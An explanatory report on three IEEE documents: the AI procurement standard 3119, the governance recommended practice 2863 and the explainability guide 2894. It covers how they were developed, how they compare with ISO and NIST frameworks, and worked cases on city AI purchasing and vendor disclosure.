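# IEEE standards for AI procurement, organizational governance and explainability

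## What the three documents are and how they relate to the IEEE 7000 series

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional society that also develops technical standards, including Wi-Fi's. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), is best known in AI ethics for the 7000 series, a family of standards on ethical questions in the design of autonomous and intelligent systems. Three IEEE documents outside that series deal with how organizations buy, govern and explain artificial intelligence. IEEE 3119-2025 covers the procurement of AI and of automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or substantially supports decisions about people, whether or not it uses machine learning. IEEE 2863-2026 covers the governance of AI inside an organization. IEEE 2894-2024 covers explainable AI, the methods that make a system's results understandable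 to people. The number after the hyphen is the year IEEE approved the document.

### How an IEEE document comes about

A project begins with a project authorization request (PAR), which sets the title, initial scope and responsible committee. A "P" before the number, as in P2863, marks a project or a draft. The New Standards Committee (NesCom) reviews each request and advises the IEEE SA Standards Board. An authorization can change over its life, as NesCom's October 2025 recommendations show (IEEE SA, 2025). New projects got until December 2029, about four years. NesCom also supported extending P2863 to the end of 2026 and P2976, an explainability project, to the end of 2027. It let a project on post-quantum cryptography lapse at its sponsors' request.

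A working group writes the draft, which goes to a ballot when the responsible committee judges it ready. IEEE's rules require at least 75 percent of the balloting group to return a ballot and at least 75 percent of the yes and no votes to be yes. The working group must also address the comments it receives. A second committee of the Board, the Standards Review Committee (RevCom), then reviews the result and recommends whether to approve the draft. Most of the votes in RevCom's public recommendations for 27 March 2025, the day 3119 passed, were unanimous (IEEE SA, 2025).

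After the Board approves a text, IEEE's editors prepare it for publication. That took eight weeks for 3119 and nearly six months for a standard on AI licensing. In the meantime IEEE may sell an "approved draft", and 2863 is at this stage. An approved document stays active for up to ten years. IEEE makes it inactive if nobody has revised it by then, and a balloting group can vote to withdraw it earlier. AI changes a lot in ten years, so an "active" label is weak evidence that a text is up to date.

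IEEE is a private society and cannot oblige anyone to follow what it publishes. Others can create that obligation, as when a city writes IEEE 3119 into a contract or a legislature cites it in a statute. The terms of the contract or statute then determine how far the obligation extends. A contract can make even a recommendation binding if the parties word it that way.

### Standard, recommended practice, guide

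IEEE publishes three kinds of document and distinguishes them by verb. A standard sets requirements with "shall", a recommended practice states a preferred course with "should", and a guide suggests approaches with "may" and leaves the choice to the reader. Of the three documents on AI, 3119 is a standard, 2863 is a recommended practice and 2894 is a guide.

Claiming to comply therefore means something different for each document. A public agency that claims conformity with 3119 is claiming to have met the requirements that apply to it, and an auditor could in principle check them one at a time. A company that follows 2863 is taking IEEE's advice, and it can depart from that advice for a good reason and still honestly say that it used the document. IEEE 2894 contains hardly anything to comply with, so a vendor that advertises a "2894-compliant" product is telling the buyer only that its engineers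 drew on a guide.

IEEE's own labels do not consistently separate standards from recommended practices and guides. In the approvals of May and June 2026, IEEE SA (2026) listed 2863 under "New Standards", although the title on the same line identifies it as a recommended practice. The online records also give both 2863 and 2894, which is a guide, the status "Active Standard". Used this loosely, "standard" means anything the Standards Board has approved, so a document's title is a more reliable indication of its type.

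### Where each document stands

The table covers the three documents and four related projects. Of the committees listed, the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee is part of the IEEE Computer Society. The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society and the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology each have their own standards committee.

| Number | Subject | Kind | Committee | Authorized | Approved | Published | Status |
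|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3119-2025 | Buying AI and automated decision systems | Standard | Social Implications of Technology | 23 Sep 2021 | 27 Mar 2025 | 23 May 2025 | Active |
| 2863-2026 | Governing AI in an organization | Recommended practice | Artificial Intelligence | 13 Feb 2020 | 4 Jun 2026 | No date in IEEE's record | Active; on sale as an approved draft |
| 2894-2024 | Explainable AI | Guide | Artificial Intelligence | 29 Jun 2023 (see below) | 15 Feb 2024 | No date in IEEE's record | Active |
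| 2840-2024 | Responsible AI licensing | Standard | Artificial Intelligence | 5 Sep 2019 | 12 Nov 2024 | 2 May 2025 | Active |
| 3198-2025 | Machine-learning fairness | Standard | Artificial Intelligence | 10 Nov 2022 | 12 Feb 2025 | 26 May 2025 | Active |
| P3396 | AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility | Recommended practice | Artificial Intelligence | 21 Sep 2023 | – | – | In development |
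| P2976 | Requirements for explainable AI | Standard | Computational Intelligence | Modified 4 Nov 2025 | – | – | In development |

The IEEE SA (2025) list for March of that year includes the approval of 3119, and IEEE SA's *IEEE Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the dates for 2863. A reseller dates 2863 to 2 September 2026, but its entry for IEEE's 2026 text still has "Approved Draft" in the title, so that date is poor evidence that the final edition has been published.

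IEEE SA's record for 2894 gives an authorization date of June 2023, less than eight months before the Board approved the guide. That would be very quick, so it may be the date of a renewed authorization. Something similar seems to have happened with IEEE 7003, the standard on algorithmic bias. The record from IEEE SA (2025) puts its authorization in September 2023, but Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from a British research institute, refers to seven years of work.

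The Board's lists of approvals are a better place to check a standard's status than IEEE's overview pages, which lag behind them. IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* still lists 3119, 2840 and 3198 as projects, and the Computer Society's page on its *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* still lists 2863 as one.

Two of the four related projects are now finished standards. IEEE 2840-2024 covers licences that allow people to use AI software on condition that they avoid certain harmful uses. According to the scope reproduced in AI Standards Hub's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024), the standard specifies what drafters must consider when writing such a licence. This may include the purpose of a responsible AI licence, common definitions for the parts of an AI system, and the laws of particular jurisdictions, such as the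 EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

IEEE 3198-2025 is closer to a test manual. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Evaluation Method of Machine Learning Fairness* (2025), it categorizes the causes of unfairness, presents the widely used definitions of fairness, and specifies metrics for each definition and how to calculate them. Its test cases set out the conditions and procedures for an evaluation. A buyer could use it to ask a vendor for a fairness measurement calculated by a specified method, though someone must first decide which definition of fairness suits the case.

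P3396 is still a draft. IEEE SA describes it as a framework for defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility throughout a system's life. *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (2025), written by people active in the project, explains its reasoning. The paper separates process risks, which arise from how developers build and run a system, from outcome risks, which arise from the system's outputs and their effects. The distinction matters for a model that writes text or code, since a careful development process does not guarantee harmless output. The paper is the participants' own account, and a ballot can still change the draft.

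Unlike 2894, which is a guide, P2976 would set conditions that a system has to meet to count as explainable. The Board approved a new scope and title for P2976 on 4 November 2025 (IEEE SA, 2025). Neither P2976 nor P3396 is among the new standards IEEE SA (2026) listed for June to September 2026.

### The 7000 series and its links to the three documents

The series grew out of the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which IEEE launched in April 2016, according to Horizon. The initiative's main product was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long report whose 2019 edition is based on eight general principles: human rights, well-being, data agency, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse and competence. These principles are too general for engineers to apply directly. The 7000 series was IEEE's attempt to turn them into working documents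 on narrower subjects such as privacy, algorithmic bias, employers' use of staff data, fail-safe design and machines that imitate empathy.

IEEE 7000-2021 is the most general of them. It gives organizations a process for bringing ethical values into a system while they explore the concept and develop the design. The team first describes how and where people will use the system. It asks those affected which values are at stake, ranks the values, and turns them into requirements that engineers can design to and check. It then looks for risks to those values in the design and keeps stakeholders informed of its decisions. A team designing a monitor for care homes, for instance, might learn that residents care most about privacy, and write a requirement that no image leave the room. The standard does not prescribe which values should take priority, so two teams can follow it and build quite different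 products.

The clearest documented link between the three documents and the 7000 series is *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE SA names that report in the scope of the procurement project as the foundation for the standard's view of procurement, so 3119 and the 7000 series share a source. That does not mean that a buyer who uses 3119 has to apply IEEE 7000, or that a vendor who applied IEEE 7000 has satisfied 3119. IEEE's public summaries of 2863 and 2894 mention neither *Ethically Aligned Design* nor the 7000 series.

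The three documents are also linked to the 7000 series through their committees. The Social Implications of Technology committee, which produced 3119, also produced IEEE 7012-2025 on machine-readable privacy terms and runs several newer 7000-series projects. The Artificial Intelligence committee, which is responsible for 2863 and 2894, produced IEEE 7015-2026 on data and AI literacy. The two committees jointly sponsor P7999, a project on ethics oversight within organizations that IEEE SA authorized in September 2024. IEEE SA's *PARs Under Development* lists it under the Social Implications committee. P7999 is the closest in the series to 2863. A shared committee means shared oversight and probably some shared members, but it isn't evidence that one text borrows from another.

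It is harder to tell how much the people working on the three documents overlap with those working on the 7000 series. The records name a different chair for each working group: Gisele Waters for 3119, Gary Marchant for 2863, Lixin Fan for 2894 and Gerlinde Weger for IEEE 7003. Christy Bahn, an IEEE SA staff member, is the programme manager for all three documents outside the series. Jeanine DeFalco chairs P3396 and is vice-chair of the Artificial Intelligence committee, so at least one officer helps oversee work both inside and outside the series. The records do not list ordinary members, and there may well be more overlap among them. A book chapter by Waters and Miller summarizes IEEE's published AI governance standards and its ethics certification programme, then presents P3119, the procurement standard, as a new category of standard.

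The other connections are only similarities in subject. IEEE 2894 and IEEE 7001, which covers the transparency of autonomous systems, both concern whether people can understand what a machine did. IEEE 3198 and IEEE 7003 both concern unfair results. The standards in each pair may work well together, but the public summaries show no formal link between them.

The same Board approves all of these documents by the same route, so a number outside the 7000s does not mean a lower rank. How demanding a document is depends on its type. IEEE 7010-2020, on human well-being, is a recommended practice, so it is less demanding in form than 3119. The numbers do not sort neatly by subject either. In 2026 the committee behind 3119 opened P7024, a project on procuring and validating forensic technologies.

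### Access and certification

The greater practical difference is in access to the texts. IEEE offers IEEE 7003-2024 as a free PDF through its GET Program, as IEEE SA confirms on the working group's site, and IEEE 7000-2021 is free there too. The three documents outside the series cost money. One reseller charges US$172 before tax for the 177 pages of IEEE's 2025 procurement standard and US$102 for the approved draft of 2863. The related standards are shorter and cheaper, at US$60 for the 19 pages of IEEE's 2025 edition of the licensing standard and US$64 for the 37 pages of IEEE's 2025 fairness standard. These sums are small for a government department but more of an obstacle for a resident or journalist who wants to check whether the department did what it said.

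IEEE SA also runs an AI ethics certification programme, *IEEE CertifAIEd*, through which individuals and organizations can demonstrate responsible practice against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Explainability falls under transparency, and accountability is also a concern of 2863. However, the criteria are the programme's own, and a CertifAIEd mark does not certify conformity with 3119, 2863 or 2894.

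IEEE sells a separate online course on procurement that takes four to five hours and includes a final assessment. IEEE SA gives each person who completes it a certificate and a digital badge, but an agency whose whole purchasing team has the badge may still not run its purchases as 3119 requires.

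## Organizational governance: IEEE 2863

Organizational governance of AI means deciding what an organization will use AI for, who is accountable for the results and how the governing body will oversee that use. The governing body may be a company's board, a city council or a charity's trustees. IEEE 2863-2026 is a recommended practice written largely for such bodies.

### Governance, management, design and regulation

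Suppose a hospital is considering software that drafts discharge letters. The governing body should decide whether a letter may go out before a doctor has read it, and which executive answers for an incorrect letter. Managers are responsible for choosing the product, training the staff and fixing faults. ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard for governing bodies, divides responsibility the same way. According to the sample pages in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 38507:2022* (2022), managers should choose the AI system in line with the governing body's guidance. The governing body stays accountable for everything the organization does and cannot delegate that accountability.

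Designing one system is a narrower job than governance. The engineers who build the letter-drafting software decide what it must do and test whether it works as intended, and IEEE 7000 is meant for that kind of work. Governance covers every AI system the organization builds or buys, and it includes deciding whether to use AI at all.

Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, call state regulation, which can carry penalties, "hard law" and private governance "soft law". IEEE 2863 is soft law. The two overlap in practice because someone inside the organization has to make sure it obeys the law. Montagnani and Passador (2026) treat the EU's AI Act as a regime built on internal processes and propose a duty of "AI due care" for company directors, which would require them to understand the technology, look ahead for risks and build rule-of-law principles into their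 oversight. They also discuss the danger of "performative oversight". A board that adopts 2863 without changing any decision would be an example.

### Six years from authorization to approval

IEEE authorized the P2863 project on 13 February 2020, before the committee now responsible for it had met. IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee Meeting Draft Minutes* (2021) record its first meeting on 22 February 2021, under Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham. The members took over several AI projects from a committee on learning technology and postponed a decision on those held by the Computer Society's standards board. P2863 does not appear in the minutes, but it may have been in the second group.

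Gary Marchant's working group needed more than the usual four years. In May 2024, the committee that reviews authorizations recommended extending the project to the end of 2025 (IEEE, 2024), and in October 2025 IEEE listed a request to extend it by another year (IEEE, 2025). On 4 June 2026, IEEE approved the second draft, dated March 2026.

The final edition does not yet appear to have replaced the approved draft. In August 2026, IEEE SA's online record still had "Approved Draft" in the title. By late October, IEEE's list of the committee's active projects no longer included P2863, which is consistent with drafting being finished but does not show that the edited text has been published. If editing takes as long as it did for the AI licensing standard, the final edition is due about now (early December 2026). Editing should not change the substance, but page numbers may shift, so citations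 should give the edition.

### How the scope changed

The original scope covered governance criteria "such as safety, transparency, accountability, responsibility and minimizing bias", and steps for implementation, performance auditing, training and compliance. A statement of purpose, which AI Standards Hub reproduces in its entry for the project, added a third task, describing how an organization should deal with outside rules and expectations, including government regulation, professional codes, recommendations from academics and campaigners, and public values.

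IEEE SA's approved scope is structured differently. It calls for principles that the governing body "should consider and prioritize", processes for putting them into effect, and case studies of specific AI applications. The case studies are meant to show how to use the processes, "including resolving tensions between Principles".

The most important change is probably the word "prioritize", which implies, as a plain list of criteria would not, that an organization sometimes can't meet them all and must then choose among them. The approved scope also gives that choice to the governing body, whereas the original referred only to organizations.

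The approved scope no longer mentions training, compliance or outside rules, though the full text may still cover them. It is unclear when the working group changed the scope, because IEEE's project page still carried the original version in April 2026, a month after the date on the draft that passed.

### The principles and processes

The approved draft has 77 pages. IEEE's summary does not list the principles or processes, but the catalogue keywords give a fair idea of them. A reseller's copy of the IEEE SA entry lists 23 keywords, besides general ones such as "governance", without separating principles from processes. The sorting below is an inference from their order.

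The first 15 read like principles:

- human oversight, controllability and accountability
- safety, security and privacy
- transparency, explainability and trustworthiness
- non-discrimination, well-being and "social balance"
- stewardship and environmental sustainability
- competency and effectiveness

The other eight seem to be processes. Life cycle oversight would follow a system from the first proposal to retirement. Auditing checks what happened, and incident response deals with failures. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Value chain management concerns suppliers and customers, and intellectual property assessment presumably concerns rights in data, models and output. The last two are ethics oversight and the identification and engagement of stakeholders.

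Fifteen principles are a lot for a board to keep track of, and several of them conflict. Human oversight can make a system slower and less effective. Testing for discrimination may require data on ethnicity or health that the organization should not hold under the privacy principle. The document includes case studies, presumably because of these difficulties.

### An illustration: transparency against privacy

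IEEE's summary does not identify the applications in the case studies, so the following case is an illustration and does not come from the document.

A housing association uses software to score applicants by need. Applicants who miss out want to know why, and the fullest answer is that the household that got the flat scored 20 points more than they did because a child there has a disability. In a village where three families applied, everyone can work out which family that is, so the association would disclose a child's medical condition to the neighbours by giving this answer. Better software will not remove this conflict between explanation and privacy, because it does not come from a fault in the software.

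The trustees first have to decide who is owed what information. An applicant needs her own score, the factors behind it and some idea of what would change it. The public has an interest in the weights and overall results. Only an auditor needs to compare named households. With these needs separated, the trustees can put privacy first in letters to applicants and still have someone check the rankings. They might require that no letter reveal anything about another household, and that an independent auditor compare a sample of cases in confidence every year.

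EU law limits their choice. It gives health data special protection, but it also gives people some rights to information about automated decisions that significantly affect them, so the association could not simply stop explaining its decisions.

Under this rule, a losing applicant can no longer check whether the winner's score was right and has to trust the auditor. The trustees have to accept this drawback knowingly. They should therefore record why they chose the rule, name the manager who may make exceptions, and ask for reports on the number of appeals, the errors the auditor found, and any letters that still exposed a neighbour. They also need to decide in advance when they would stop using the software. The staff can estimate the error rate, but the trustees have to decide whether, for example, one wrong ranking in 50 is tolerable when the rankings determine who gets a home.

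Several of the processes in IEEE's keywords would help here, though none determines whether privacy or transparency should take priority. The association could consult tenants and applicants before it sets the rule (stakeholder engagement), and it would need a plan for when a letter discloses too much (incident response).

### Four comparable documents

By the time IEEE approved 2863, boards and managers already had three well-known documents on the same subject, and IEEE itself had begun another.

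| Document | Date | Main reader | What it offers | Basis for certification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 38507 | April 2022 | Governing body | Guidance on accountability, oversight and policies | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 2023 | Organizations that build or use AI | Voluntary outcomes to work towards | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Organizations that build, provide or use AI | Requirements for a management system | Yes |
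| IEEE 2863 | Approved June 2026 | Governing body | Principles, processes and case studies | No |
| IEEE P7999 | In drafting | People and organizations doing ethics oversight | Framework for qualifying people and certifying organizations | Intended |

ISO/IEC 38507, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the closest standard to IEEE 2863. Its premise is that an organization's existing governance may no longer work once it uses AI. One of its examples is an instruction to "defer credit repayment until after the holidays", which a colleague would understand but an AI system might not carry out correctly. Today's language models would handle that sentence far better than the systems of 2022, but controls designed for human staff still rest on assumptions that may not hold for software.

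The practical advice that follows is that the governing body should review how it directs, oversees and evaluates the use of AI, and how it reports on that use to stakeholders. It may need members who know more about AI, more frequent reviews, or a subcommittee on risk or ethics. It should be willing to change or abandon a project, and should pay particular attention to the point at which a system stops presenting options and starts acting on them without a human. iTeh Standards' sample shows that later clauses cover decision-making, data use, culture and values, compliance and risk. No clause heading mentions conflicts between principles, but a board would almost certainly meet some when applying the clauses on values and risk.

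ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which an organization controls and keeps improving its AI work. An outside auditor can check these and issue a certificate, which is useful to a company whose customers ask for proof. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, a 2025 survey of the field, finds that the AI Act's demands on organizations have much in common with ISO/IEC 42001 and IEEE 7000. A certificate is therefore a good start on legal compliance, but it does not prove it. It also does not show that the board made wise choices, since two certified companies can set very different limits on what they will do with AI.

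The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and free, and groups its outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture. "Map" establishes the context of a system and its risks, "measure" assesses those risks, and "manage" decides what to do about them. The framework focuses mainly on risk, and much of it is for people who work on particular systems, whereas 2863 starts from the governing body.

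P7999 covers only one item from the list of keywords, ethics oversight. IEEE plans a base standard and two parts. One part would set the qualifications for overseeing AI ethics in an organization, perhaps with specialisms such as language models or self-driving vehicles. The other would provide measures for certifying that an organization has working procedures for this oversight, including feedback gathered after a product is on the market. A board could follow 2863's advice to set up ethics oversight and use P7999 to help judge who is fit to carry it out. All three P7999 drafts were still in development in October 2026.

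### The objection that 2863 is late and repetitive

All three finished documents were created and came into use between IEEE's authorization of P2863 and its approval. More guidance keeps appearing. Six days after the approval, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, proposed 12 practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. Four of them concern governance across the organization, including the role of the board, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on more than 1,200 existing resources. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of regulatory approaches, describes IEEE's standards as a valuable way to turn principles into requirements but calls for them to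 be more enforceable and more agile. IEEE 2863 does badly on enforceability because it is a recommended practice, and on agility because it took over six years.

IEEE 2863 also overlaps heavily in content with NIST's framework, which already covers safety, security, privacy, fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. The IEEE standard adds something on well-being and environmental sustainability, which are less prominent in NIST's framework, but many other lists of principles have been available to boards for years.

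The delay had one advantage, since a document finished on schedule might have missed red teaming, value chains and intellectual property. These topics are not in the 2020 scope, and they became far more pressing once companies began to build on other firms' generative models. However, NIST had already covered all three in a 2024 supplement on generative AI.

The better defence of 2863 is that organizations lack help with applying principles, and especially with choosing between them. Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, summarizes a Conference Board survey of 130 executives at large companies, which found that many companies have formal AI principles but apply them unevenly. CSET's guide, which contains 1,200 resources, starts from the observation that organizations often lack practical guidance. The NIST framework acknowledges that its aims can conflict, giving interpretability and privacy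 as an example, but leaves the resolution to the values and circumstances of each case. A set of worked cases could show a board how others might reason toward a decision.

The strength of that defence depends on the case studies. A case study that reaches a decision and states who loses by it would give boards something hard to find elsewhere, but one that ends by advising them to "balance" transparency and privacy would add little to what NIST published in 2023. IEEE promises in its summary to resolve tensions but gives no example, and six months is too short to show whether organizations that use the document make better decisions. An organization that already works with ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework has little reason to buy 2863 for its principles and processes alone. A board starting from nothing would find them more useful, though ISO/IEC 38507 is a shorter introduction, at under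 30 pages.

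## Procurement: IEEE 3119

Even if a board sets sensible limits on AI, a department can still buy a product that breaks them. Purchasing matters most to organizations that cannot build their own systems, including many local governments. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that five of the seven US cities they studied had no capacity to develop AI themselves.

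IEEE 3119-2025 sets requirements for AI procurement, the process by which an organization obtains an AI system from an outside supplier. The process starts when staff work out what problem they have, before they approach any vendor, and continues until the contract ends.

### Buying AI, using AI to buy, and buying other software

People also use "AI procurement" to mean using AI to buy things, for example by having a language model draft requests for proposals, check invoices or compare bids. IEEE SA's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement*, an article promoting the standard, uses the term in both senses, but the standard covers only the buying of AI. The two activities put different people at risk. If a city buys a faulty system for assessing benefit claims, the city may refuse residents money they are entitled to, whereas a faulty tool for scoring bids mainly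 harms vendors and taxpayers. As of late October 2026, no US federal acquisition rule governed how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

ISO/IEC/IEEE 41062, *Software engineering* (2024), covers ordinary software purchases. It describes methods for acquiring software of any size from an outside supplier, including custom-built, off-the-shelf and open-source products and online services. The standard already includes a feasibility study, risk management, an acquisition team and criteria for evaluating proposals, so these steps are not new in 3119. It treats security and safety as attributes to consider but sets no specific requirements for them or for cloud services.

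IEEE 3119 focuses on risks that AI poses but conventional technology does not. A payroll program applies the same rules in every town, but a model trained to recognize road damage from photographs of desert streets may do badly in a snowy city.

### Why the working group wanted a separate process

Gisele Waters, who chaired the working group, explained its reasoning in IEEE SA's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*, written soon after the project began in 2021. She argued that traditional government procurement models were "no longer fit for purpose". Governments were using automated systems to support or replace decisions about people's liberties, safety and access to services, and purchasing rules did not always give buyers a cautious way to assess such systems. One product can also affect communities in many places, so buyers need to ask what a system built elsewhere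 will do to their own residents.

Waters has an interest in the matter because she and Cari Miller, who also worked on the standard, founded the AI Procurement Lab, which teaches responsible AI purchasing and collaborated with IEEE on its training course. But Johnson and colleagues provide independent support for her view. City IT reviews typically checked a product's security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. They did not usually check whether it worked as claimed or whether local conditions matched the data behind it, because reviewers of conventional software tend to assume that someone has programmed it correctly. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could use products behind a vendor's paywall, and once harms appeared, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated.

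These findings show that buyers need better questions, but not necessarily a standard this long. Three of the seven cities had already changed their practices for AI.

### How the scope narrowed

The 2021 authorization was broader than the resulting standard. The original scope, which is still on IEEE SA's project page, included AI that governments develop in-house and systems that public bodies and companies develop together. The 2025 scope covers only commercial products and services and expressly excludes specific guidance on in-house or joint development. The abstract limits the standard to purchases under a formal contract or contract framework.

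A narrower standard is probably easier to apply, since buyers and developers need different instructions. But it doesn't cover a city that trains its own model, which has to find guidance elsewhere, perhaps in IEEE 7000. It also doesn't cover a city that tries a free tool without a formal contract.

The intended readership of IEEE 3119 has grown. The 2021 statement of purpose referred to "agencies", while the 2025 version refers to "organizations". IEEE SA now recommends the standard to private companies too. The scope still describes government entities serving the public interest, so a company would have to adapt parts of the standard.

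The working group also changed the stages. The 2021 plan had problem definition, planning, solicitation, evaluation of the technology and contract execution. The final text has separate evaluations of the vendor and the product, and it replaces contract execution with negotiation and monitoring. Monitoring is important for AI because an update can change how a system behaves long after the buyer has tested it.

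### The six processes

Waters says the standard contains more than 26 tools. IEEE SA's *IEEE Responsible Procurement of AI training* teaches three kinds. A risk appetite analysis sets out how much risk, and what types, the buyer will accept. A scoring rubric describes what earns each score, so that evaluators judge bids consistently. A risk register lists each risk with its likelihood, severity, the person responsible and the planned response.

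IEEE's public summary lists the six processes but not their requirements. The table adds details from statements by IEEE SA, Waters and Miller and from normal purchasing practice. Its matching of tools to processes is an inference.

| Process | What the buyer does | What it produces | Tools that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Identifies the need and decides whether AI suits it | Problem statement and limits on risk | Risk appetite analysis |
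| Solicitation preparation | Turns the need into requirements and questions | Request for proposals | Risk register, vendor questionnaire |
| Vendor evaluation | Judges the company | Scored shortlist | Scoring rubric |
| Solution evaluation | Judges the product in local conditions | Test results and remaining risks | Scoring rubric, risk register |
| Contract negotiation | Divides duties and liabilities with the vendor | Signed contract | Risk register |
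| Contract monitoring | Checks the system and the vendor's performance | Reports and decisions to fix, suspend or stop | Risk register |

### A pothole detector that reported homeless camps

In November 2025, Miller described a case on a podcast by NASPO, an association of US state procurement officials. A city, which she thought was in Tennessee, had attached an AI monitoring device to its trash trucks. Because the trucks already went down every street, the device could report potholes to the streets department. The city also hoped to add laser sensors to measure each hole's depth. Then the system began sending back information on homeless encampments, which nobody had intended.

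Miller did not say how the city acquired the system. Suppose the device was a camera and the city bought it under a formal contract, following IEEE 3119.

The city would define its pothole problem before considering a camera. Waters stresses that AI may or may not be the answer to a buyer's need. If holes stay open for weeks because the city has too few repair crews, a detector will only lengthen the queue for repairs. If the delay comes from finding the holes, the team can consider AI and ask what could go wrong. Miller's team includes a programme manager, a lawyer and IT staff as well as the purchasing officer, and sometimes an ethicist. One of them should notice that a camera passing every house will also record people. The city might accept a system that misses one pothole in five but refuse to collect information about residents. Miller adds that buyers must decide at this stage whether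 they are willing to do their share of the work to reduce the risks.

During solicitation preparation, the team turns these limits into requirements. IEEE SA considers this step important because it helps buyers ask for transparency about data, mature governance and the ability to adapt to new regulation. The city would ask what the model can recognize besides potholes, whether staff can switch those functions off, and where the images go. A request for "AI street monitoring" would invite vendors to offer the functions the city wants to avoid.

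Vendor evaluation assesses the company bidding for the contract. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees scored each bidder from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to choose three for a live demonstration. A rubric for AI could add the vendor's record of handling faults and its control over the suppliers that provide its data or host its images. The city should also set a minimum score for privacy so that a vendor can't make up for poor privacy with a low price.

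For solution evaluation, the city could run one truck on a route where inspectors have counted 100 potholes. If the system sends 90 reports and 80 of them correctly identify different potholes, it has found 80 percent of the potholes, and about 11 percent of its reports are false alarms. To find the encampment problem, which neither figure measures, the city has to send the truck past places where people sleep outdoors and have someone read everything the system transmits.

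During contract negotiation, the city and the vendor agree on duties that address the remaining risks. The vendor might have to delete images that show no potholes before the truck transmits them, give notice before it changes the model, and stop transmission on request. Miller points out that a buyer also needs its own process for redress because the vendor will not provide one, so someone at the city must be ready to answer a resident who learns that a truck photographed her tent.

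The encampment reports came to light while the system was in use, which is the period contract monitoring covers. The risk register would name a person to check a sample of reports every month and specify what happens if they contain anything except road damage. The laser upgrade would need a new evaluation because it changes what the system records. A harder problem could arise if another city department heard about the encampment data and asked for it. That department's use of the data would be a new purpose, so the team should take the request back to problem definition and public discussion.

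Miller's story does not show that following 3119 would have prevented the problem. Waters responded to the story by warning about free pilots, which can leave a city dependent on a vendor before any public debate. If this system began as a free pilot without a formal contract, the standard would not have covered it.

### The attempt to test the draft

The standard's developers tried to test the draft with public agencies. Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Aims to Strengthen AI Procurement with Sandbox Testing Approach*, which summarizes the developers' own account, describes a plan to use regulatory sandboxes, where agencies can try new procedures with fewer legal constraints. The developers engaged with 12 agencies. An EU agency and a consortium of UK local governments were promising partners, but lengthy approvals became an obstacle.

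It is unclear whether either partner later tested the draft. The version described had only five processes, without solicitation preparation, so a trial would not have covered all of the final standard. Agencies that need a long time to approve a trial may need longer to change how they buy, which could slow adoption.

### How cheap AI escapes purchasing checks

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in technology departments, and read the cities' purchasing handbooks, policies and templates. Purchases that went through a full competition tended to follow six steps, but cities acquired many AI tools through a shorter process. Because cities use price as a rough measure of risk, they let staff make small purchases at their own discretion, often with a government card. Even a free transcription tool can pass residents' private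 information to its vendor, so price is a less reliable guide to risk for AI tools than for supplies such as pencils.

An IT director in one city said there was little control over purchases below the cost limit and that the department often could not see them. Staff in some cities could also adopt a contract that another government had negotiated, often without adding terms of their own. Other cities had closed part of this gap in oversight. One sent anything involving a company, including donations, through a central review.

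The researchers recruited through their own contacts, and their sample skewed towards large cities. They did not interview vendors or residents. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can escape the usual checks, but it cannot show how often this happens across the country.

### What vendors disclose

A full review still depends on what the vendor reveals. Johnson and colleagues heard of vendors that gave no basic information about their systems unless the buyer asked. One team went through a chatbot procurement without discussing the risk of false answers.

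The GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments formed in 2023, has written a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions for buyers to ask vendors, on subjects such as training data, testing and intended use. More than 300 public-sector organizations use it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers used a three-point scale to score how much each vendor disclosed.

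Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for. Of the 39 fact sheets, 22 got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one fact sheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so buyers could not easily compare products.

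Vendors have reasons to be vague in their fact sheets: they treat the coalition's public register of these sheets partly as advertising, and they worry about competitors and legal risk. Still, people on both sides found the fact sheets useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer learns little but can then ask who does the review and what they check.

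Kuehnert and colleagues worked with the coalition's leadership and recruited interviewees from participating organizations, so these interviewees may like the fact sheet more than other buyers would. Such a bias is less likely to have affected the low scores, because they are based on the vendors' written answers.

### Which of these problems the six processes could address

Neither study tests IEEE 3119. Johnson and colleagues finished their interviews nine months before IEEE approved it, and Kuehnert and colleagues studied a different tool. Still, several of the problems they found match one of the standard's six processes.

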